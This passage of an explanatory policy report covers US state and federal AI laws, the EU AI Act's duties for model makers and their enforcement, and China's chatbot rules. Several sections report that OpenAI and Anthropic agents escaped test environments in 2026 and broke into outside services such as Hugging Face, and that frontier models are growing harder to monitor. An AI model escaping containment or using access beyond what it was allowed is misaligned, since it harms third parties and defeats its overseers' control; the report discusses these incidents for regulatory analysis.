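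The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 point to a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. Developers must report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in did not meet those conditions.

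### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it much closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Bullock considers the transparency provisions of the three laws substantially identical. The laws differ mainly in enforcement and outside checks, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out many of these differences.

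| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, signed September 2025 | Law, signed December 2025 | Law, enacted 2026 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force in July 2026; Illinois laws usually start on 1 January |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
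| Outside audit | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used outsiders | Optional, as in California | Compulsory for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to write detailed rules | No general power | Yes, for the Department of Financial Services | None stated |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

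Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside assessments. Legislators removed the requirement in New York after opposition, and in California without having reached agreement on it. Illinois kept it. Bullock doubts that the Illinois version will work well, because developers pay their own auditors and the state has few experts to supervise them.

### Companion chatbots

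State chatbot laws deal with much more common harms. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies that offer them to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing the user to crisis services. Companies must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

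California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a similar crisis procedure. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Unlike SB 53, the law lets people harmed by a breach sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Researchers should then have a count that doesn't depend on companies choosing to publish one, though it won't show whether the referrals helped.

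The reminders may be less effective than the crisis procedures. Sewell Setzer became attached to a Character.AI character even though the service displayed a notice that its characters' words were made up.

Enforcement is at an early stage, and states have not needed chatbot laws to begin it. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, largely under the state's consumer protection law, alleging that the company had endangered children. Such a suit can seek penalties for past conduct, but a chatbot law has the advantage of setting out in advance what every company must do.

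### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which both parties in Congress had supported almost unanimously. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. It also covers some threats to publish such images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

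Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek more than $50,000 per violation. The first person convicted under the Act, a man in Ohio, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to crimes that included publishing AI-made sexual images of people he knew.

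The Act would have helped only some of the people whose photographs Grok altered. It covers nudity and sexual acts, but usually not an edit that puts a woman in a bikini. It also places no duty on the company that makes the image software. A victim has to find each image and ask for its removal, and a slightly altered copy may need another request. State laws, such as those San Francisco used against "nudification" websites, can apply to the people who run the software.

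### Floors, ceilings and the line between development and use

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also forbid state laws that don't conflict. A federal law can set a *floor*, which every company must meet but states may exceed by requiring more, or a *ceiling*, which states may not exceed. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would have to accept 15 days under a ceiling.

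Congress can also block state laws without replacing them. In 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium.

Later proposals would stop states from regulating a model's development but let them regulate its use. A law that bars landlords from rejecting tenants by algorithm clearly concerns use, and a law on what data a company may train on clearly concerns development. Chatbot laws are harder to classify. A company can meet a requirement to display a crisis line by adding a few lines of code, but it may have to retrain the model, which is part of development, to meet a requirement that its chatbot never encourage self-harm.

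### The executive orders

After Congress rejected the moratorium, President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so his order of 11 December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband funds, from states that had them.

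In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Colorado has since replaced that law with one that Bullock describes as less onerous and more business-friendly. The lawsuit may have contributed to the change, but the original law already had many opponents in Colorado, and the legislature had delayed it once before the order was issued.

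The administration became more worried about frontier models after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws, in April 2026. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered compulsory review before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary programme, in which developers let the government test models for dangers to national security and cybersecurity before public release. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had made its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

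The government can also compel companies. On 12 June it used export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. He argues that even if the danger justified the order, officials were improvising with powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no proper hearing.

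### The bills in Congress

In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft, which also covered jobs, education and research, would have turned much of the three states' approach to frontier developers into federal law and added licensed outside assessors. In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that laws on use and deployment were exempt.

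The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many laws this would displace. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says it would displace the three frontier laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-made images, sound and video. Bullock expected judges to go much further. He pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, a court could strike down any state law that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they train a model. Bullock thought this would almost certainly include Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child abuse images, and might include chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

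The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also found opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

Obernolte and Trahan revised the part on frontier models and introduced it separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which places narrower limits on state law. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk from frontier models: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. They would keep their laws on children, the use of AI and their own purchasing. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, so existing laws may not survive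 despite the word "new".

The FRONTIER Act would cover some companies that the revenue test in California's SB 53 leaves out. Under the bill, a company counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that spends $400 million a year on AI development would be large under the FRONTIER Act, because it spends $1.2 billion over three years, but not under SB 53. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

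That body would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. None of the three state laws sets such a limit. The test is weak, though, because a developer can plausibly predict enormous benefits from almost any frontier model.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace improvised measures like the one against Fable 5. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development or use for up to 90 days after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order only with a new finding. A provisional order could come sooner and last 45 days. The company could demand a quick hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

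In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some models, and override state AI laws. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By mid-September they had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In October the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat announced her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

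Two more House proposals appeared on 19 November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports and allow emergency orders against dangerous models. But Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

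| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Law | No general ban on state laws |
| Executive order of December 2025 | In force, binds federal agencies | Lawsuits and pressure through funding |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary for companies | None directly |
| Great American AI Act | Draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it | Three-year ceiling on laws about model development |
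| FRONTIER Act | Bill, under revision | Ceiling on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Proposal | Would override state AI laws, extent unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Floor |

### One national rule or many state ones?

Obernolte and his co-sponsors argue mainly that companies need one standard rather than what Scott Peters, a California Democrat, calls a "fifty-state patchwork". This argument is weak for frontier models at present, because only three states have laws on them, the laws are very similar, and the companies they affect most can easily afford the extra paperwork. Small software firms have more trouble with differing state laws, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of the laws that affect them in place. The argument will become stronger if states begin to require different changes to how developers train their models.

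Bullock makes a better case for federal action, arguing that states lack the means to do this work. A state can require an audit, but the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing and enforcing technical rules, and only the federal government can handle the most serious national security questions. The June draft would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year. This is a good argument for a federal law, but Congress could give CAISI the same money and powers and still let states set stricter rules.

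Congress may still be unable to pass a law without a ceiling. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept one, and Trahan agreed to it in exchange for rules that many Republicans had resisted. Bullock would accept states giving up their laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for a strong federal version of them. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June draft did. The consumer group Public Knowledge changed its position and now backs the bill for this reason, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the ceiling and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. SB 53's whistleblower protection might survive, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas that the bill reserves for federal law.

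On the other side, CSIS calls the states test beds whose experiments should inform federal law. So far, state experience is mainly evidence of which bills can pass. The strictest proposals failed, and modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law. There is no published evidence yet that any of these laws has prevented an accident. California's is less than a year old, and New York's has not taken effect. Frontier laws also make poor experiments, because a developer that changes its safety practices for California will usually change them nationwide, leaving no unaffected state for comparison. State chatbot laws are much better suited to such experiments.

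The states' stronger claim is that they act when Congress does not. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees since the start of the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bullock worried most that the June draft would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable. If a federal ceiling blocks those laws and Congress fails to update its own, the country could be left with rules designed for the models of 2026. A sunset clause reduces that danger, and so does letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, as both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would. California could then still sue a developer if a commerce secretary had no interest in enforcing the rules, though only for breaking the federal standard.

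The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If a federal ceiling on state rules took effect before those requirements, it would leave a gap. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal requirements apply. That would add very little work for companies, because they already comply with SB 53.

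### What may change in January 2027

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, when they will chair the committees and decide which bills get a hearing. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the party's growing interest in preventing harm from AI.

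This improves the chances of a floor, because Democrats will no longer need Republican chairs to bring a bill forward. But Democrats disagree. Trahan and Peters have sponsored a ceiling, while Jacobs and Beyer want a floor. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump can veto a law that lets states go further. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. His administration has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, so any deal may still include some kind of ceiling.

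The states' position will get stronger. RAISE takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins, and by then companies will have spent a year complying with SB 53. Members of Congress who want to override those laws will have to explain why a federal law would protect people better than rules companies already follow.

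## What does the European Union require of model makers?

The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to every provider that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American companies that sell their models in Europe must therefore follow them, whatever Congress decides about state AI laws. All providers must keep records and publish some information. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce the risks and protect their models from theft.

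### Duties for every provider

Article 53 of the Act sets out the basic duties. A provider must write technical documentation covering, for example, how it trained and tested the model and how much energy that took. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do. A firm that sells hiring software built on someone else's model needs that information to meet its own duties under the Act.

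The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, under which website owners can forbid others to copy their content for data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. In the Commission's template, the provider lists the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. A newspaper can often learn from the summary that a provider used its website, but not which articles it used.

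Providers of free and open-source models have fewer duties. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, they need not keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The reasoning is that open-source models help research and are already fairly transparent. But these providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal that data.

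The exemption does not cover every open-weight model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that restrict services with very many users. Llama models do not qualify because Meta's licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Models with systemic risk do not qualify under any licence.

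| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

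### Extra duties for the most capable models

Article 55, summarised in the last row of the table, applies mainly to models above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. About a dozen providers worldwide have passed this threshold, according to the French open-source consultancy inno3. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it. Since providers can estimate compute in advance, the notice may be due before training ends.

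The provider must then evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The Act includes very little on how to do these things, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models.

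### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter first writes a safety framework, much like the voluntary ones that OpenAI and Anthropic already had. For each model it must then consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

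Next the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, using published research, records of past incidents and its own tests. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with tools that a capable attacker might have. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The company also runs lighter tests during development to find dangers well before launch.

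The company then compares the results with limits, or "tiers", that it set beforehand. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in how people use the model.

The size of the margin can decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose a company measures cyber risk by the share of expert-level hacking tasks that a model completes. Its framework allows an ordinary release below 40%. From 40% to 70%, the company must monitor accounts and block requests for attacks. Above 70%, it may not release the model until it has stronger safeguards. A new model completes 62% of the tasks, but the company adds a margin because skilled users may get more out of the model. With a margin of 12 percentage points, it has to plan for 74% and cannot release the model yet. With a margin of 5 points, it plans for 67% and can release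 the model with monitoring and blocking in place.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict who can use the model, or keep it off the market. If the risk is acceptable, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains the decision, normally by the time of release. It keeps watching for problems afterwards and, for its most capable models, updates the report at least every six months.

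The AI Office does not license models or approve them in advance. The company still chooses the tiers and the margin, as it does under a voluntary framework, but it has to justify them to an authority that can demand the evidence, run its own tests on the model and impose a fine. This is an improvement on a company promise, provided the authority has enough staff to read the reports and the confidence to reject a bad one.

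### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

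Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the Code. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, while Meta has to explain its own methods and why they are adequate. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

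Signing does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Signatories can also still face scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they were among the first companies to receive formal questions.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. The table shows how the amendments changed the timetable.

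| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
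| Bans on systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk delay can last much longer than the table suggests. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system for a high-risk use such as hiring that is on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. An employer could buy screening software in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if nobody modifies them.

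The new bans apply to the image software itself, unlike the American Take It Down Act. They cover systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. They also cover systems built for other purposes if their lack of reasonable, effective safeguards makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result. A general image tool such as Grok could be banned on this second ground, though its provider would have a defence if the tool had good safeguards and a determined user got past them once.

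The AI Office and national authorities share responsibility for enforcing the bans. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok on X meets both conditions. Most "nudification" websites meet neither, so national authorities supervise them and have the harder job of pursuing small operators who may be outside the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement will depend on member states appointing those authorities and giving them enough resources.

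### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider under Article 93 to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the worst cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

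A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases. This can fix the problem much sooner than a long dispute over a fine would, but Christoph warns that if the Office accepted vague assurances, other companies would conclude that it wants to avoid confrontation.

Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the cap would be more than €9 billion. The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a company that meant no harm can still be fined for negligence.

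The European Commission presents these powers as a fallback. In its guidance for companies, it describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and notes that one important thing would not change in August.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

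More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the summary of their training content or had ignored informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year by then, which suggests that compliance was poor before companies could be fined.

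Some providers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and mentioned several Chinese companies without naming them, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

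By then the Commission was looking into that summer's break-ins by both companies' agents. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission found them insufficient. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

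As of 6 December, the Commission has not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission is preparing to do so, perhaps this month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

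### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Both companies could argue that the Act does not apply, because the break-ins happened during tests. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of the question, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The Commission's introduction to the Act, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption similarly.

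Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service. A Commission official replied that the Office will not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, notes that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

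The comparison is a good reason for a regulator to have this power, but it does not show that the AI Office has it. The exemption depends on whether the provider has released the model, not on where the harm occurs. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks out of a simulation does not fit that definition well.

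*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports a better argument from the Commission, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's entire life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one such run as the same model, so if a company was already selling a model in the EU when it tested a version with fewer safeguards, the test came after the model's release. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the OpenAI models involved, Sol, as the company's flagship. Euronews, however, reported that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The Commission should be able to settle the timing for each model by checking its release date and which training run it came from.

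The Act is harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that OpenAI's report on Hugging Face gave the broadest role to an internal research model, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research similarly argues that the Act starts to apply when a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. For example, a company whose engineers rely on an unreleased model to write code every day is no longer just testing it.

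This argument has limits too. The Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United States. A hacking test also looks much more like testing than daily office work does. On the other side, Recital 97 says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely internally if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply when internal use does affect people's rights, for example when an agent takes private data. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law and cannot create a duty by itself.

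On balance, the Commission has a strong case over models that were already on sale, or that share a training run with one that was, and a weak case over a purely internal model. The same difficulty arises with the reporting duty. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software, but no report was due if the exemption covers that test.

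Only the EU's courts can settle the dispute for good, unless legislators amend the Act first. An amendment could apply the duties to any model that exceeds the compute threshold and that a company uses or tests with access to outside systems. Properly isolated research would remain exempt, which would give companies a good reason to isolate it.

### Burden and changing rules

Executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU in July 2025 to pause the Act's main duties for two years. They feared that unclear and overlapping rules would hold European companies back. The delay to the high-risk rules gave them part of what they wanted. The Omnibus also simplified some requirements for a new category of "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

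The complaint is stronger for the lower tier of general-purpose models than for the upper one. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP can afford to test it, and most of those companies had promised to do much of this work anyway. A small developer that trains a model just above 10^23 FLOP has to produce the documentation, copyright policy and summary with far fewer staff. The open-source exemption does not help a developer that needs to sell its model under a restrictive licence.

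Another complaint is that the rules keep changing. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for constant experimentation, which makes it less stable than an ordinary product law. Companies that had prepared for the high-risk rules in August 2026 have good reason to be annoyed. But fixed rules would suit AI badly, since even the compute threshold is already out of date. The Code is easier to revise than the Act, so it is a sensible place for the details that change fastest.

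### Delay and political pressure

Other critics think the EU is too slow and too timid. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By then companies will have retired many of them, but people will still be running open-weight ones.

Investigations under the Digital Services Act are the closest guide to how long a case may take. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but took almost two more years to impose its first fine. A case against OpenAI that took as long would end in late 2028, when the models involved will probably be obsolete. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with a market ban can say that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He thinks it is more important to work out which powers could prevent the next incident,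 such as cutting a model's internet access until its provider has fixed the problem.

The American government has also put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Outsiders cannot tell how much this has influenced the AI Office. The Omnibus did not weaken the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly affect American companies, and the Office used its new powers within a month. But a request for information carries little political risk for the Commission, so a large fine on OpenAI would be a much better test of its independence.

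In November, several European campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to support the Office's enforcement, up to and including fines and market bans. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### Thirty-six people

That warning matters because the unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. Christoph reports that the campaign group Pour Demain, one of the letter's organisers, recommends at least 160 by 2030. The Omnibus has also given the AI Office as a whole more systems to supervise.

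The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appoint outsiders to evaluate a model, and recover some costs from companies it finds in breach. The Act leaves most of the testing to providers, so the Office's staff mainly have to check their work. Because enforcement is centralised, companies cannot seek out the most lenient of 27 national regulators, as critics say they have done under the GDPR.

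About a dozen providers are above the systemic-risk threshold, so 36 people works out to about three per provider. That may be enough to read reports and ask good questions, but probably not to investigate several large incidents at once. Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in alone would mean going through the records of more than a thousand agents. Hiring will not solve the problem quickly, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models and the companies under investigation also want to hire them.

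## How do China and other countries regulate these systems?

The EU's AI Office usually receives a company's risk report around the time the model goes on sale, but China's regulator expects test results before the public can use a chatbot. China also hosts leading developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it can set conditions while they are still building a model. Only the United States has comparable power over frontier models. South Korea, Japan, Britain, Brazil and India mostly have to regulate models that foreign companies have already built.

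### How a Chinese chatbot gets permission

China has no general AI law, although three groups of legal scholars have drafted model versions, the latest at Nanjing University, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The government has instead issued a separate rule for each new use of AI. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), deepfakes and other synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023). The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also runs much of the country's internet censorship.

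The generative AI rule covers services for the public in mainland China, but not models that a company only trains or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must assess its security and register it before launch. In practice this applies to almost any public chatbot. The provider sends the assessment results to the CAC's provincial office, which can also run its own tests. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

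China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, set out tests for chatbots in 2024 and later turned them into a national standard. A provider must sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. It must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. If it asks the chatbot 1,000 of these, at least 900 answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

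The list of 31 risks begins with political ones: incitement to overthrow the state, separatism and damage to the country's image. It also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The generative AI rule also requires content to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese chatbot will typically refuse to answer a user who asks about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. TC260's document mentions malicious code and biological weapons as dangers to watch, but includes no specific test for either. A model could therefore pass even if it can give dangerous help to a trained biologist.

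Other governments could adopt China's numerical pass marks without the political content. The EU's Code of Practice lets each company choose its own limits, which makes a failure harder to prove.

### Labels, companions and the Cybersecurity Law

China has required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video since September 2025, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). An embedded label is stored in the file's data and identifies the service that generated the file. Platforms must check for these labels and warn users about content that appears to be AI-made. The rule is aimed at fraud and false information, but embedded labels also help the authorities trace where a file came from. They are easily lost, since a screenshot of an image does not copy the original file's data.

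China's newest major rule addresses emotional dependence on AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the December 2025 draft as a significant expansion beyond earlier concerns about online content. The draft covered AI that imitates human communication and thinking and interacts emotionally with users, a definition that could include only companion apps or nearly all chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that it took effect on 15 July.

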